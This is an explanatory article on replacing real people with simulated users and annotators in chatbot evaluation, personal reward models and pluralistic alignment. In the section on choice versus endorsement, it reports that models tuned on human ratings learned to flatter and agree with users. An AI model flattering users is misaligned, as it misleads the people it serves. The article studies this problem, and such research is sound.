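Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that simulated user by 20 points but made no detectable difference to people. A developer who tested only with the simulated user would have reported a large improvement. A larger role-playing model did not significantly help, but a larger fine-tuned one did. The assistants were small and were given only writing tasks, so the size of the gain may not carry over to the leading chatbots.

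Role-playing models are easier for AI agents to deal with than real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared the two on customer-service tasks. Agents completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were polite and gave all the necessary information at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 15% of people's.

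Such errors matter less when the aim is only to find the best of several assistants, because an easy simulated customer may help them all equally. This may be why *SimulatorArena* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion, that simulated users can be an effective and cheap substitute for people in evaluations.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy in one experiment. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which, and ranked them. GPT-4o then took each participant's place, using a profile that included the person's own description of how an AI should behave.

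Across all participants, the four models' relative popularity was almost the same in the simulated rankings as in the human ones, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. These correlations are based on only four models, and one of the two simulations reversed the top two.

The results for individuals were much weaker. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite model 40% of the time after reading that person's actual conversations and 32% of the time after holding conversations itself, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. The published odds imply that the most popular model came first in about a third of the human rankings, so always naming that model would have done as well as GPT-4o did after its own conversations. GPT-4o was no longer a leading model by 2026, and a newer one might do better.

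### Personal reward models and pluralistic alignment

A single reward model for everybody hides how strongly people feel. For example, 60% of users might favour answer A by 3 points on their own scale of scores, while the other 40% favour answer B by 10 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses A 95% of the time and the second almost never does. A then wins 57% of all comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher. But the average of A's score minus B's is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2, so B is better for users on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that standard preference training can for this reason fail to satisfy users even on average, and that in some settings the possible loss has no upper limit. The argument depends on one person's points being worth as much as another's, which not everyone would accept.

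Some researchers therefore fit a reward model to each person. A common way to do this with little data is to write the person's score for an answer as

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …,

where each f measures a feature of the answer, such as its length or formality, and each w is the weight that this person gives to the feature. Everybody shares the features, so a new user only has to make enough choices to reveal the weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) learned its features from synthetic preferences and then tested them on 28 volunteers. After 15 choices, the volunteers preferred personalised answers to ordinary GPT-4o answers 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. Here synthetic data supplied the general structure and real people supplied their own weights.

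Many tests of personalisation involve no real users. In part of *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), eight publicly available reward models took the place of users. This test can show whether a method distinguishes between reward models, but people may differ in other ways. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) describes such substitutes as the norm and warns that they may make personalisation look better than it is.

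In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, tuning a model to each person's own ratings gave only a small gain over tuning it on everybody's. After one reply from each of four models, participants chose the one tuned to their own past ratings 31.8% of the time, the one tuned on everybody's pooled ratings 28.5%, the untuned model 22.0%, and a model with a description of them in its prompt 17.7%. Most of the benefit came from training on ratings by a varied group of real people.

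Personalisation is one form of pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three versions of pluralistic alignment, drawn from work published in 2024. An "Overton" model presents the range of reasonable answers, so it would mention both coffee and tea. A steerable model answers from a particular perspective when asked. A distributional model gives each answer as often as the population does, so if 60% of people choose coffee, it would answer "coffee" 60% of the time.

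Overly similar annotators damage the distributional version most directly. Occhipinti and colleagues' results count against relying on demographic profiles for the steerable version. Building an Overton model takes less information, because the developer only has to know that a reasonable minority view exists, not how many people hold it. But if simulated annotators never express the view, the developer may not learn that it exists.

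Simulated people could also stand in for the public when a developer consults people about a model's rules. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes a real consultation, Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped decide the principles for training a chatbot. The resulting model was less biased on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests. Simulated citizens could comment on a thousand draft rules overnight, and some of their objections might be useful. Amin and colleagues, who otherwise favour simulation, accept that the people affected by some decisions need to take part in them, even if their views can be estimated accurately.

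### What people choose and what they would endorse

Preference training teaches a chatbot which of two answers people choose when they see them side by side. People might not endorse the same choice after more thought, or after acting on the advice. Kirk and colleagues found signs of this conflict. Models tuned on human ratings flattered users and agreed with them more than untuned models did, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and they also behaved more like a friend. Participants favoured both traits, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the replies. Every 100 extra characters in the first reply multiplied the odds that people would choose it by 1.57.

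A more accurate simulation of people's choices would not solve this problem, because those choices can be a poor guide to what is good for users. GPT-4o's simulated participants rewarded flattery and long answers about as much as the real participants did, so a chatbot trained on the simulated choices would also learn to flatter users and give long answers.

The experiment did not ask participants whether they would reject flattery on reflection, and some might decide that they value encouragement. When shown the description of good AI behaviour that they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People's general wishes may be more stable than their choices between particular answers, though it is also easy for people to agree with something they wrote themselves.

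Researchers can try to collect considered views directly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) mentions a method called reflective verbal reward design, which builds a person's reward model from a dialogue in which they criticise examples. Researchers could also tell a simulated person to reflect before choosing, but the result would be hard to check because there are few records of what real people conclude after reflection. Amin and colleagues' finding about reasoning modes also suggests that a model that reasons for longer about what a group would say may instead give its own view of the right answer.

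### The dispute over simulation, and how to test it

Human preference studies are not always expensive, although low cost is the usual argument for simulating preferences instead. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour for sessions that lasted 52 minutes on average, so wages for all 530 people came to about £5,500. That is affordable for a final test, but paying people at the same rate for the millions of judgements that a large training run might use would not be.

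Rare situations are a stronger reason to use simulated people. A developer may want to train a chatbot to respond well to someone in immediate danger, and it would be wrong to practise on real people in danger. Simulated users can act out such a conversation thousands of times. However, the developer has to specify the situations, because Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users left to themselves held much more uniform conversations than people did. The rarer the situation, the fewer human conversations there are for checking whether the simulation is realistic.

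Critics worry most about circularity, in which models trained on human preferences supply the preferences for the next models. The formula for trained odds shows how this could exaggerate a preference even if each step were faithful. Suppose human feedback has given a chatbot odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of coffee. As the annotator, it would choose coffee 60% of the time, and training it further on those choices with a penalty weight of 1 would multiply its odds by 1.5, to 2.25 to 1. Each further round would square the odds again, to 5.1 and then 25.6 to 1, so after three rounds the 60% majority would become 96%. Restarting each round from a neutral model or using fresh human choices would prevent this.

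Both sides accept tests on real people. Dubois and colleagues intended their simulated annotators for comparing training methods, and expected developers to train the final model on human feedback. Amin and colleagues recommend regular human audits, with separate checks for each group. Suh and colleagues, who showed how badly a role-playing user can mislead, judge a simulator by whether real people prefer the assistant it trains. The statistical corrections described earlier, which use a sample of human answers, can also remove some of the bias from simulated judgements.

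A small survey can detect a large error in a simulation. If 60% of people prefer coffee and the simulation predicts 95%, asking 20 people will nearly always expose the mistake, because the standard error is only 11 points. Telling 60% from 65% would take about 740 people. The developer needs a sample that large from each group they care about, because a check on the whole population can miss an error about a minority. To test endorsement as well, researchers could ask the same people a month later, once they have acted on the advice, whether they still prefer the answer they chose.
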